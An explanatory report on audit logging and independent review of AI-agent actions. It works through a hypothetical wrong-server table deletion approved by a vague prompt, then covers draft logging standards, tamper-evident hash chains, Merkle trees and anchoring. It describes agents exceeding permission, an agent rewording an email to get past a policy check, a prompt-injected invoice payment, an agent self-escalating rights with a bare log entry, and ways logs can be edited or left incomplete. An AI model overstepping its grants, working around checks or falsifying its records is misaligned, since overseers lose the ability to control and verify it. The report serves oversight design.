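# Audit trails and independent review of privileged AI-agent actions, and why approval logs go unchecked

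## Privileged actions, approvals and audit trails: the basic ideas

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, approvals and results that lets someone other than the people involved check them later. Accountants and computer administrators have relied on such records for decades. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, now delete data, change access rights, send messages and spend money with their owners' authority. As with earlier systems, the question is whether a person who was not there can later find out if anyone entitled to allow a given action had done so.

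The US standards institute NIST defines an *audit log* in its glossary as a chronological record of system activities. It defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct and examine the events around a security-relevant operation, from its beginning to its result. Any list of events with times is therefore a log, but many logs would not qualify as audit trails because a stranger could not work out from them what happened.

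### A deleted table

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to free disk space on the test database by removing tables that no program uses any more. The agent works through an account called "db_admin", which has access to both the test database and the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. After listing some tables, the agent requests the deletion of "orders_2024", and the request specifies the production server. The engineer sees the prompt "The agent wants to run a database clean-up. Approve?" and clicks "approve", and the table is deleted. The agent's log gains one line, "15:42, run_sql, approved, success". Company rules allow a deletion in production only if the data's owner has given permission in advance, for that specific table, through the change-management system, and the owner had given none.

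The language model can only produce text, so the harness carried out the deletion. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happens during a run. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for internet standards, describes the cycle. The agent passes the user's instruction and other context to the model, and the model's output selects a tool. The agent then invokes that tool and returns the result to the model, repeating the cycle until the task ends. Each request to use a tool is a tool call, which consists of a function's name (here "run_sql") and its arguments (here the server and the deletion command).

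The database accepted the command because the agent sent it with credentials borrowed from "db_admin". Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never have access to credentials, because hostile text in a document could get it to disclose them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about a hosted agent service, describes a stricter design in which the credentials for external tools are stored in a vault, a proxy uses them, and the harness never handles them either. Both designs protect the credentials, but neither would have saved the table, because the account has the same broad rights wherever its password is stored.

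Security researchers have long called the underlying problem the "confused deputy", in which a program uses its legitimate authority for a purpose that authority was never meant to serve. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* with an agent that has permission to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the payment goes out with valid credentials. The deleted table, by contrast, involved no attacker and resulted from a wrong server name.

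A privileged action here is one that uses elevated rights or has effects that are expensive or hard to undo. The deletion meets both criteria. An email with a confidential attachment to an outside address meets only the second, even if any employee could have sent it. Surapani and colleagues class external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments as high-risk, and want a person to approve them again before the agent proceeds. Whether an action is privileged often depends on its arguments. The same deletion command would have been routine on the test server, so a reviewer cannot tell the two calls apart from a log that records only the function's name.

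### Able, permitted, confirmed, recorded

The log line "approved, success" runs together four facts that need separate evidence.

The agent was able to delete the table because its account had the rights and it could reach the server. Both depend on configuration, which anyone can check before the agent runs. Whether the agent had permission is a separate question. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy allows it. They note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific action. At the online shop, permission would have been a grant, recorded outside the agent in the change-management system, specifying what may happen, who may do it and until when.

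The engineer's click was a confirmation, a sign in the agent's own interface that a person agreed. Kasselman and colleagues write that such interactions "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the agent must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. The engineer was in any case the wrong person to ask, since the rule gives the decision to the owner of the data. An action can also be authorised without its own confirmation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that a person approve a limited batch of actions through the authorisation server instead of confirming each one in the agent's interface.

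The fourth fact is the record. Zhao takes a logged confirmation to show only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account. Neither a logged confirmation nor a proper grant shows what the person understood or intended. But a grant has a stated scope and is not written by the agent, so a reviewer can compare it with the actions that ran.

An authorisation failure is an action that went ahead without a valid permission covering it, whether or not it caused harm. Deleting "orders_2024" would still have been an authorisation failure if the table had turned out to be a useless duplicate. The failure would also have been worth finding, because the next table deleted might not be a duplicate.

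### Before, during and after the action

People and software can check an agent's action at three moments, and product descriptions tend to blur them under the word "oversight".

Approval comes before the action and can prevent it, but the approver may see very little. The engineer's approval box, for example, showed only a vague phrase and a button. Surapani and colleagues want an approval prompt to show the operation, the target, the arguments and the sources that influenced the request, and to let the approver allow, refuse, edit or narrow the request.

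In live monitoring, a person or program watches the agent's calls as it works and can halt the run or withdraw the agent's access. If the agent starts deleting tables, and each deletion takes a fraction of a second, monitoring is too slow to save the first table but might save the second. It works better against slow sequences, such as when an agent reads a sensitive file and starts composing an email some minutes later.

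Review happens after an action, so it cannot prevent that action. But the reviewer knows the outcome, can gather records from several systems and has time to examine the whole sequence of events. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the sequence matters. An agent's first attempt to send an email triggers a policy check, so the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email and its approval, nobody can tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or worked around the rule.

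Review also depends on the records made at earlier stages. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot later add details that no one captured, or retroactively strengthen a record's protection. A gate that checks each call before it runs is therefore useful for recording the decision with its full context as well as for stopping the call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as a property of the whole run, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both during and after execution.

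Independent review also requires that the reviewer neither took nor approved the action and does not control the records. It is sensible for an engineer to reread the agent's log the next morning, but that is not independent review. Besides yes and no, Nian and colleagues allow for a third result, in which the record does not contain enough to decide whether the action complied with the rule. A reviewer who had only the shop's log would have to report this third result.

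### What changes when the actor is an agent

Human administrators also delete the wrong tables, and ordinary software also writes its own logs, but AI agents differ partly in the volume of their actions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) write that the scale and range of these actions could grow exponentially. Procedures that assume a ticket and a manager for each sensitive change would be hard to scale to that volume. A 2025 article from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent that adjusts computing capacity creates hundreds of short-lived identities, none with a named owner, that vanish before access-management tools can register them.

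An agent also decides at run time which steps to take. A conventional service account runs a stable program, so an auditor can read the program to learn why something happened. An agent's reason may lie in a document it read a few minutes earlier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore says that an operator must be able to find out afterwards why the agent took an action and which input caused it. ISACA's scenarios include an agent that raises its own permissions for half an hour and leaves one log line, which gives the reason as needing them for the task and names no approver.

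Shared accounts make it unclear who acted. If the engineer, two colleagues and the agent all use "db_admin", the database's log shows which account deleted the table but not which of them was using it. Delegation makes the problem worse. Surapani and colleagues explain that in an ordinary application, a logged change can be traced to a login session and from there to a person. When one agent splits a task and passes parts of it to others, each agent may present a valid identity even though the connection to the person's original request has been lost. Surapani and colleagues consider the final call more dangerous than one with no credentials because it looks legitimate to every system that checks it. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such trails coherent.

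How far a reviewer can rely on a log depends on who wrote it, and the harness that carried out the deletion also wrote the log entry about it. Storing the log elsewhere does not change this. In Anthropic's service, the session log sits outside the harness, so it survives a crash, but the harness still writes the events into it. A legal duty to keep logs does not solve the problem by itself. Zhao observes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording in high-risk systems without specifying whose records would settle a claim.

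A system outside the agent's control can help by separately logging the same actions. The shop's database server can do this if someone has turned on its logging and the agent's administrator account cannot turn it off or edit the log.

### Four ways an unapproved action goes unseen

Suppose three months pass and nobody at the shop has noticed that the deletion lacked permission. This could have four explanations, which call for different fixes.

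A log entry may lack the fact a reviewer needs. For example, "15:42, run_sql, approved, success" doesn't identify the table or server. Nian and colleagues use a similar example, in which a database call is logged without its query. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, no number of other logged events can make the rule decidable. In the extreme case, the entire entry is missing. Integrity, which means that stored entries have not changed, doesn't prevent this because it doesn't guarantee completeness, which means that every relevant event was recorded.

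The record may also be false. For example, the log might name the test server as the target when the command went to production. A bug could cause this error without anyone lying, or the harness might store the model's own summary ("removed one unused test table") as though it were an observation. Cryptographic seals such as hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, can expose later edits but do not ensure that an entry was true when it was written.

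In the third case, the record is accurate, but the recorded approval does not cover the action that ran. The engineer agreed to "a database clean-up", and the action deleted a specific table on a specific server. An approval can also come from someone without the authority to give it, refer to arguments that later changed, or remain in force after its purpose has ended. Surapani and colleagues note that a call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Hurried readers can easily overlook this cause because they see "approved" in the log and read no further.

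Finally, perhaps nobody compares the records. The database server's log shows the deletion at 15:42, but the change-management system has no grant for it. Both records are correct and complete, but different teams hold them. The remedy is reconciliation, which means matching two separately written records in both directions and following up every entry that appears in only one.

One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine a careful reviewer with unlimited time. If the reviewer still couldn't decide, a fact is missing from the record. If the reviewer would be confident but wrong about what ran, the record is false. If checking the approval's scope or matching the log entries would have revealed the failure, the problem is that the approval was flawed or that no one read the logs, and better logging alone will not fix it. Real cases can combine several causes, and no single kind of evidence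 bears equally on all of them.

| Cause | Evidence that bears on it | Where that evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The record lacks the needed fact | Required fields in laws and draft standards; inspections of what agent software logs; proofs about what a given record can settle | A standard can demand a field that deployed systems leave empty |
| The record is false | Experiments that alter records, or make a harness write falsely, and test who notices | Planted errors may differ from errors that arise on their own |
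| The recorded approval does not cover what ran | Tests that change an action after its approval; studies of how people respond to approval prompts | Participants in a study rarely have their own data at stake |
| Nobody compares the records | Usage data, surveys of organisations, incident reports | Respondents describe their own diligence; incident reports cover only what came to light |

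## What laws and draft standards ask an agent log to record

A record that would let a stranger judge the shop's deletion might look like this, with invented identifiers and times:

| Field | Entry for the deletion | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 3.1, the exact model release, harness 7.4, version 12 of the "run_sql" tool | Which software acted, and is it still in use? |
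| Person represented | The engineer's own staff account | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Chain of delegation | Engineer to agent, no further agents | Did the request pass through other agents? |
| Task given | "Free disk space on the test database by removing unused tables" | Was the action part of the job? |
| Tool and exact arguments | run_sql; server: production; command: DROP TABLE orders_2024 | What exactly did the agent send? |
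| Policy version | Production change rule, version 5 | Which rule applied on that day? |
| Grant and its scope | None presented | Who had permitted this, for which table, until when? |
| Approver and what the approver saw | The engineer; "The agent wants to run a database clean-up. Approve?" | Did someone entitled to decide agree to this action? |
| Times | Prompt 15:41:48, click 15:41:51, command sent 15:42:01, reply 15:42:02 | Did the approval come first, and how long did it take? |
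| Result | Database reported success | Did the deletion happen? |
| Shared identifier | req-8841 | Which entry in another system's log describes the same event? |

With this record, a reviewer would find the failure in a minute. The task mentions the test database but the arguments specify production, nobody presented a grant, and the person who approved the action does not own the data.

Some of the entries are easy to get wrong. "None presented" is more useful than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the harness never records grants. The log has to contain the prompt's exact wording, since the next software release may change it. The shared identifier only works if it reaches the other system. For instance, the harness could add "req-8841" as a comment in the database command, so that the server's log contains it too. Otherwise the reviewer has to match entries by time, which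 is unreliable when several programs use "db_admin" in the same minute.

Version numbers help only if someone has documented the versions. Zhao points out that NIST's draft template for AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. The template therefore defines no field for approval gates or execution policies, which determined what happened at the shop.

### Writing the record before and after the action

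If a harness writes the whole record only after the deletion has finished, a crash just after the database replies would leave the table gone and no entry in the agent's log. A late record also doesn't prove that the harness checked permission before the deletion, because software can write "permission checked" at 15:42:02 even if it checked nothing at 15:42:00.

The remedy is to write two records. The first, made before the command is sent, holds the intended action, the permission relied on and the decision to proceed. The second holds the result and refers back to the first. If the second record is missing, the reviewer knows that the action may have been carried out and can check the database.

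*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for a standard log format, requires every record to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. High-risk systems must write a record before any action that changes outside data, moves money or hands work to another agent. The proposal's first version had no such rule, and Sharif concedes that a log could fully conform to that version without containing any evidence that a check had ever stopped an action.

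The new version can also mislead readers. In a record written before an action, the outcome "success" means that the action may go ahead, while in a record written afterward it means that the action worked. A reader who searches the log for "success" and ignores the timing label could mistake permission to delete for a completed deletion.

The timing label is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. Sharif treats a false label as a breach of the format, but a reader cannot detect the breach from the label alone. An optional timestamp from an outside authority would show that the first record existed by 15:42:00, and the database server's log would show that the deletion ran a second later. Another individual draft posted at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, links a record of the request as authorised to a closing record with a digest, or fingerprint,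 of the request as sent. If the server's name had changed from test to production between authorisation and sending, the two records would not match.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, these logs must serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and helping the organisations that use it to monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for an agent that deletes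 tables, so its provider must work out which events to record to serve the three purposes.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either. The engineer's click after three seconds might even suggest the opposite, but only if the log records when those three seconds began and ended.

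Article 19 of the Act's 2024 text requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use high-risk systems.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

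These rules probably would not apply to the shop, because clearing disk space is not an Annex III use. An agent counts as high-risk because of its purpose or the product that contains it, not because of how much damage its database account could do.

### The ISO and European logging standards

Two standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical content at the international level, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 relates that content to the Act. The European standard's annex is meant to give providers who follow the standard a presumption that they comply with the Act.

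Neither draft standard is in force. The international one, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, reached the final-draft voting stage on 28 August 2026, and ISO's page lists it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production work left. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May, and Zhao found it still under approval at the end of September. The German standards institute DIN lists a separate part of that framework, on human oversight, as a new draft from September.

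According to VDE's summary, the international draft, as it stood in December 2025, calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. Its list of what to record is most detailed on errors, covering codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The list also includes times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft sets no fixed format but provides a sample data structure that developers can adapt.

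This would help an engineer diagnose a malfunction, but the database executed the command to delete "orders_2024" correctly, so there was no error code or retry. A provider could still log such an event as routine operation or as a human intervention. Under the European draft, providers identify the relevant events through their own risk management, so if a provider never considered the risk of a deletion on the wrong server, its log may not include the server's name. The final texts may be more specific.

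### Drafts written for agents

The IETF has a more concrete list. Its working group on software identities adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and in September 2026 replaced it with a working-group version titled "AI Identity Management System". An Internet-Draft creates no legal duty, and its requirements bind only those who choose to implement it. The June revision, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), sets out seven items that audit events must contain, and Zhao reports seven minimum fields in the working-group version as well:

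- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system that the agent represents, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time, and an identifier that connects the request to other logs
- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- later revocations or other remedies, and their causes

An entry for the deletion could satisfy this list with the agent's name, the engineer's name, "run_sql", "execute command, allowed", a time and "req-8841". It could omit the server and the table because the tool's name alone satisfies the third item, "resource or tool". Zhao also notes that the list requires the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The minimum matters because a buyer can insist on it, though a careful developer would record the arguments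 anyway.

The list also omits the command's result. An authorisation decision is not evidence that the command ran, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out whether the table was deleted.

The list also omits the grant, which is odd because the draft says elsewhere that a confirmation in the agent's interface is not an authorisation. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent turn the user's click into a request to the authorisation server. The server can then ask the user directly, for example through a phone notification, so the approval no longer depends on what the agent displays. They admit that the existing protocol for this suits requests made at the start of a task better than those made partway through, and that more design work may be necessary. An agent that follows this procedure can still meet the logging minimum without stating which grant it used. A reviewer may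 be able to find the grant through the shared identifier, but only if the authorisation server recorded it too.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, does better on tool-call arguments. Zhao reads the entry on tool misuse in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* as a request to log them. But the top ten is a list of risks with advice and does not define a log format that two products could share. The Singapore Consensus is more general still. Its goal for developers is that authorised parties can reconstruct a whole run, which would cover almost every row of the shop's record, but it is a statement of research priorities and does not specify which fields to log.

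Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the session, the outcome and links to the previous record. It comes closest to the full record for the deletion, but it has some surprising gaps too:

| Fact about the deletion | Minimum list in Kasselman | Format in Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not required | Optional |
| Server and command | Not required | Required, but only as a hash |
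| Grant relied on | Only the decision | Only the type of credential, and optional |
| What the approver saw | Not required | Optional hash, if the agent referred the action to a person |
| Policy applied | Not required | Optional reference |
| Result | Not required | Required |
| Whether the record came before the action | Not required | Required |

Sharif's format is also a poor guide to the law. The August 2026 revision still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, though the EU had postponed them a month earlier. It wrongly attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, when both are about logging. The fields may still be sensible, but the tables that match them to legal requirements are unreliable.

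Zhao proposes that the IETF tie each approval to the exact arguments it covers and add those arguments to the minimum fields. That would fix the most serious omission with little extra work, because the harness already needs the arguments to make the call. Zhao would also have each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action, because adding fields doesn't help if an event is never recorded.

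### Who has to read the log

A company can comply with a duty to keep records without ever reading them. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, an older catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily, covers both recording and review. Under control AU-3, each audit record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of those associated with it. AU-6 requires the organisation to review and analyse its audit records at a set frequency, look for inappropriate or unusual activity, and report the findings to designated people.

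Optional additions to AU-6 include correlating records from different repositories and analysing the full text of privileged commands on a separate system. An organisation could not analyse the full text if its log stored arguments only as hashes.

AU-6 lets the organisation choose how often to review its logs, and does not by itself require a reviewer who is independent of the people under review. But if an agency's own schedule requires weekly review and nobody has looked at the logs for a year, an assessor can record a failed control, whereas the agency would pass under a rule that covers only recording.

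The AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and organisations that use those systems to monitor their operation. Neither duty requires checking whether anyone had permitted a logged action. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to inspect records, order companies under its direct supervision to preserve them, and appoint independent auditors, but they don't set a schedule of reviews.

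Kasselman and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems correlate events across agents, tools and services to detect misuse, and that operators assess compliance by auditing the evidence against their own policy. This is the closest the agent-specific drafts come to AU-6. The draft requires logging but only recommends these checks, and it leaves the compliance criteria to each organisation.

### The case against logging everything

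If missing fields cause undetected failures, one remedy is to log everything. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for signed records of agent conversations, goes far in that direction, with fields for messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. A reviewer could answer most questions from such a log, but it would also gather in one place customers' addresses, the contents of confidential files and a timed record of every employee's clicks.

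Secrets in logs are a more immediate danger. Agents send passwords and access tokens with their requests, so a log that copies full requests also contains these secrets. Kasselman describes an attacker who finds a token in a log file and uses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. The drafters propose logging an identifier or a hash of the token instead, which identifies the token the agent used without letting anyone reuse it.

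Sharif applies the same idea to nearly everything, requiring the audit trail to store hashes in place of raw inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and the same data always produces the same code. If the shop had issued a grant that specified the exact command and server, a reviewer could hash those and compare the result with the log, but a mismatch would show only that the agent had sent something else. The shop issued no grant, so the reviewer would have nothing to compare with the logged hash and couldn't tell from its 64 characters that the command was "DROP TABLE orders_2024".

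Hashing also protects short, predictable values less than it seems to. The shop has two servers and perhaps a few hundred tables, so anyone who knows the command's format could hash every combination and find the one that matches. An email address on a known customer list could be found the same way. Sharif's draft implies this limit, since under it companies are to look for personal data in audit records "even in hashed form". Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents such guessing, but then the reviewer needs the key.

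A better compromise is to choose which fields to keep readable. In Zhao's sample records of an agent that sends emails, the recipient's address is in plain text and the attachment is a hash. A reviewer can see where the file went and confirm which file it was without the log containing the file. For the deletion, the server, command and table name should be readable, and none is personal data. If a command did contain a customer's address, the harness could mask that value and keep the rest. Sharif allows companies to keep raw data for debugging in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier. This works for review only if the reviewer can access that system.

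To protect employees' privacy, Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or a role instead of the name of a person who intervenes. A stable pseudonym is fine if someone outside the team can resolve it, but a role is not enough because a reviewer can't tell whether the "engineer" who requested an action is also the "engineer" who approved it.

Storing action records is unlikely to be a serious expense. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and writes two records for each, all at the 64-kilobyte maximum that Sharif recommends, would produce about 1.3 gigabytes a day, or 230 gigabytes in six months, which is modest for a business. Full conversations and reasoning traces can take far more space. Reviewing the records is a larger burden than storing them, because nobody can read 10,000 actions a day, and extra detail in each record makes the important ones harder to spot.

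Time limits reduce the privacy risk without removing fields. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others. When someone has a right to have personal data erased, a marker replaces the record and keeps its identifier, time and place in the sequence, but not its content. Erasure could destroy the arguments recorded for a disputed action, although EU data protection law lets an organisation refuse if it needs the data for a legal obligation or claim.

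Retention periods also have to match across systems. If the shop kept its agent's log for a year but its change-management records for only 90 days, a reviewer in the fifth month would find the deletion but no grant, and could not tell whether one had ever existed.

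## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they cannot

If a company keeps a log for a year, someone could alter it at any time during that year. Suppose the shop's engineer hears in the fifth month that an auditor is coming, opens the agent's log and changes one word, so that the deletion of "orders_2024" appears to have happened on the test server. Tamper-evident storage should let the auditor notice the change, though it would not prevent it.

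### Hash chains and checkpoints

The hashes that Sharif's format stores in place of sensitive values can also protect a log against changes. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find different data that gives the same code, so an auditor who holds an entry's code can tell whether the entry has changed. A code stored next to the entry is little use by itself, since the engineer could replace both. A hash chain therefore computes each code from the previous code as well as from the entry:

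h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function. The first entry has no code before it, so a fixed value takes its place. The table applies the formula to three entries, using invented four-character codes instead of the usual 64-character ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 15:41, list tables, production | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. 15:42, DROP TABLE orders_2024, production | 9c07 | 71bd |
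| 3. 15:44, report to engineer, "space freed" | e452 | 08d6 |

If the engineer changes "production" to "test" in entry 2 and leaves the codes alone, an auditor who recomputes them gets 71bd where the log has 9c07. The engineer could write 71bd into the log, but then entry 3 would fail the check because its stored code, e452, depends on 9c07. To hide the edit, the engineer would have to replace every later code too.

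That is easy for anyone who can write to the whole file, because H is public and needs no password. The new chain ends in 08d6 and passes every internal check. The auditor can detect the change only by knowing from another source that the log once ended in e452. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest code and the number of entries, held by someone outside the owner's control. Without one, the owner can also cut off the end of the log without detection. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for biosecurity screening of AI agents, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

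BioFirewall's chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without administrator rights, but not a rewrite by an administrator. The release has a hook for publishing checkpoints but no outside party to receive them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, has the same limit and leaves operators to store the latest code elsewhere. A buyer who reads "hash-chained audit log" in a product description should therefore ask who holds the checkpoints and how often they get new ones. If the shop's outside accountant receives one every hour, an edit made ten minutes after an entry may still go unnoticed.

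### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the shop signs each checkpoint, it cannot later deny having issued e452. Two signed checkpoints with the same entry count but different codes would prove that it kept two versions of its log. But if the harness holds the key, anyone who controls the harness can sign the altered log.

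*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes giving the key to the service that receives the agent's request. At the shop, the database service would sign a receipt for the deletion, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Someone who controlled the harness could not forge this receipt. Creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, so speed is not an obstacle. But services have little reason to offer receipts, and none had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it.

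*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) deals with a machine that starts out secure and is later taken over by an intruder. At the start, it shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each log entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys, and so can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first, so it will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

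The scheme does not protect entries written after the intrusion. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a later message in which Kelsey warned that such logs work only if the machine records events accurately in the first place. Changing keys would help if hostile text led an agent to take over its own host and erase the record of its actions, but not if a bug made the harness record the wrong server.

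Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant link to a trusted one does not need the scheme, because it can send each entry there immediately. An agent that works through online services usually has such a link. Anyone who does use changing keys has to store the authentication codes carefully. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Rui Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that kept the codes in readable form beside the entries, so an intruder could delete the newest entries and restore an older code.

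### Merkle trees

An auditor checking one entry against the latest code of a hash chain needs every later entry, which in a log of a million entries means half a million on average. A Merkle tree shortens the check by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until a single code, the root, remains.

To prove that entry 2 is in a log of four entries, the log's owner supplies the entry, the code of entry 1 and the joint code of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines the result with the code of entry 1, combines that with the joint code and compares the outcome with the root. This proof needs two supplied codes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 (2^20 is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

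*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the tree to a log that keeps growing. Its proofs can contain up to twice as many codes, because they connect the entry to a particular version of the log, but the prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was among 80 million. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The log's owner can also prove that today's version contains everything in last month's version, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, relies on the same two kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a similar log for agents' actions.

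Crosby and Wallach stress that someone has to ask for these proofs. If the log's owner knows that nobody will ever check a given checkpoint, the owner can alter the entries it covers without risk of detection. They also assume that at least one auditor is honest and that auditors compare the checkpoints they receive, since the owner could otherwise show each auditor a different history. A log that nobody audits is therefore not tamper-evident in their sense, whatever data structure it uses.

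A valid proof for each entry does not show that the auditor has received all the relevant ones. In Figuera's example, a log operator returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten pass every check. The auditor could download the whole log and search it. Crosby and Wallach offer a more efficient method, in which whoever submits an entry flags it, for instance as a production deletion, and the tree carries the flags up to the root. The operator can then prove that a branch left out of the search results contains no flagged entry. This still depends on entries being flagged correctly when they are written.

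### Locked storage and public anchors

Immutable storage prevents changes to files for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a compliance mode in which no user, not even the root user who controls the whole account, can overwrite or delete a locked file before its retention date. The only way to delete the file sooner is to delete the account. The weaker governance mode lets users with a special permission delete locked files. Amazon's web console sends the necessary override by default, so an administrator with that permission could delete a log without any extra step.

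Even in compliance mode, someone can upload a new version under the same name or add a marker that makes the file look deleted. The locked version survives, but a reviewer who opens only the current version would miss it. Locks also don't protect entries that haven't been uploaded yet, so if the harness uploads its log once an hour, up to an hour of entries can still be edited.

Anchoring means publishing a checkpoint somewhere the log's owner cannot change it. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper. Current systems use timestamping authorities, public transparency logs or blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain jointly).

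In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured a blockchain-based tamper-evident log for AI agents. Their recorder chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch (of 100 events, for example), and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's hash. It publishes only the resulting hashes, so no content from the log reaches the blockchain. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.

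Publishing the codes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are illustrative. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter an event before its batch closed. Batches of ten would shorten that window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

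To test each layer, researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later event held its code. Adding Merkle trees exposed those changes too. Only anchoring exposed a fork, in which a log's owner presents different histories to different people.

The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. When two organisations can agree in advance on a neutral party, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is worth its cost when they have no such agreement and end up in a dispute. In either case, someone must preserve the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct a lost entry from a published hash.

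Their design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is nothing to chain, batch or publish.

### The formal limit

Zhao uses a simple model of an audit to prove that this gap does not depend on the particular design. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records, and may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway or an authorisation server run by other teams, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes that the account's holder gave it.

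An auditor applies a rule to the records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

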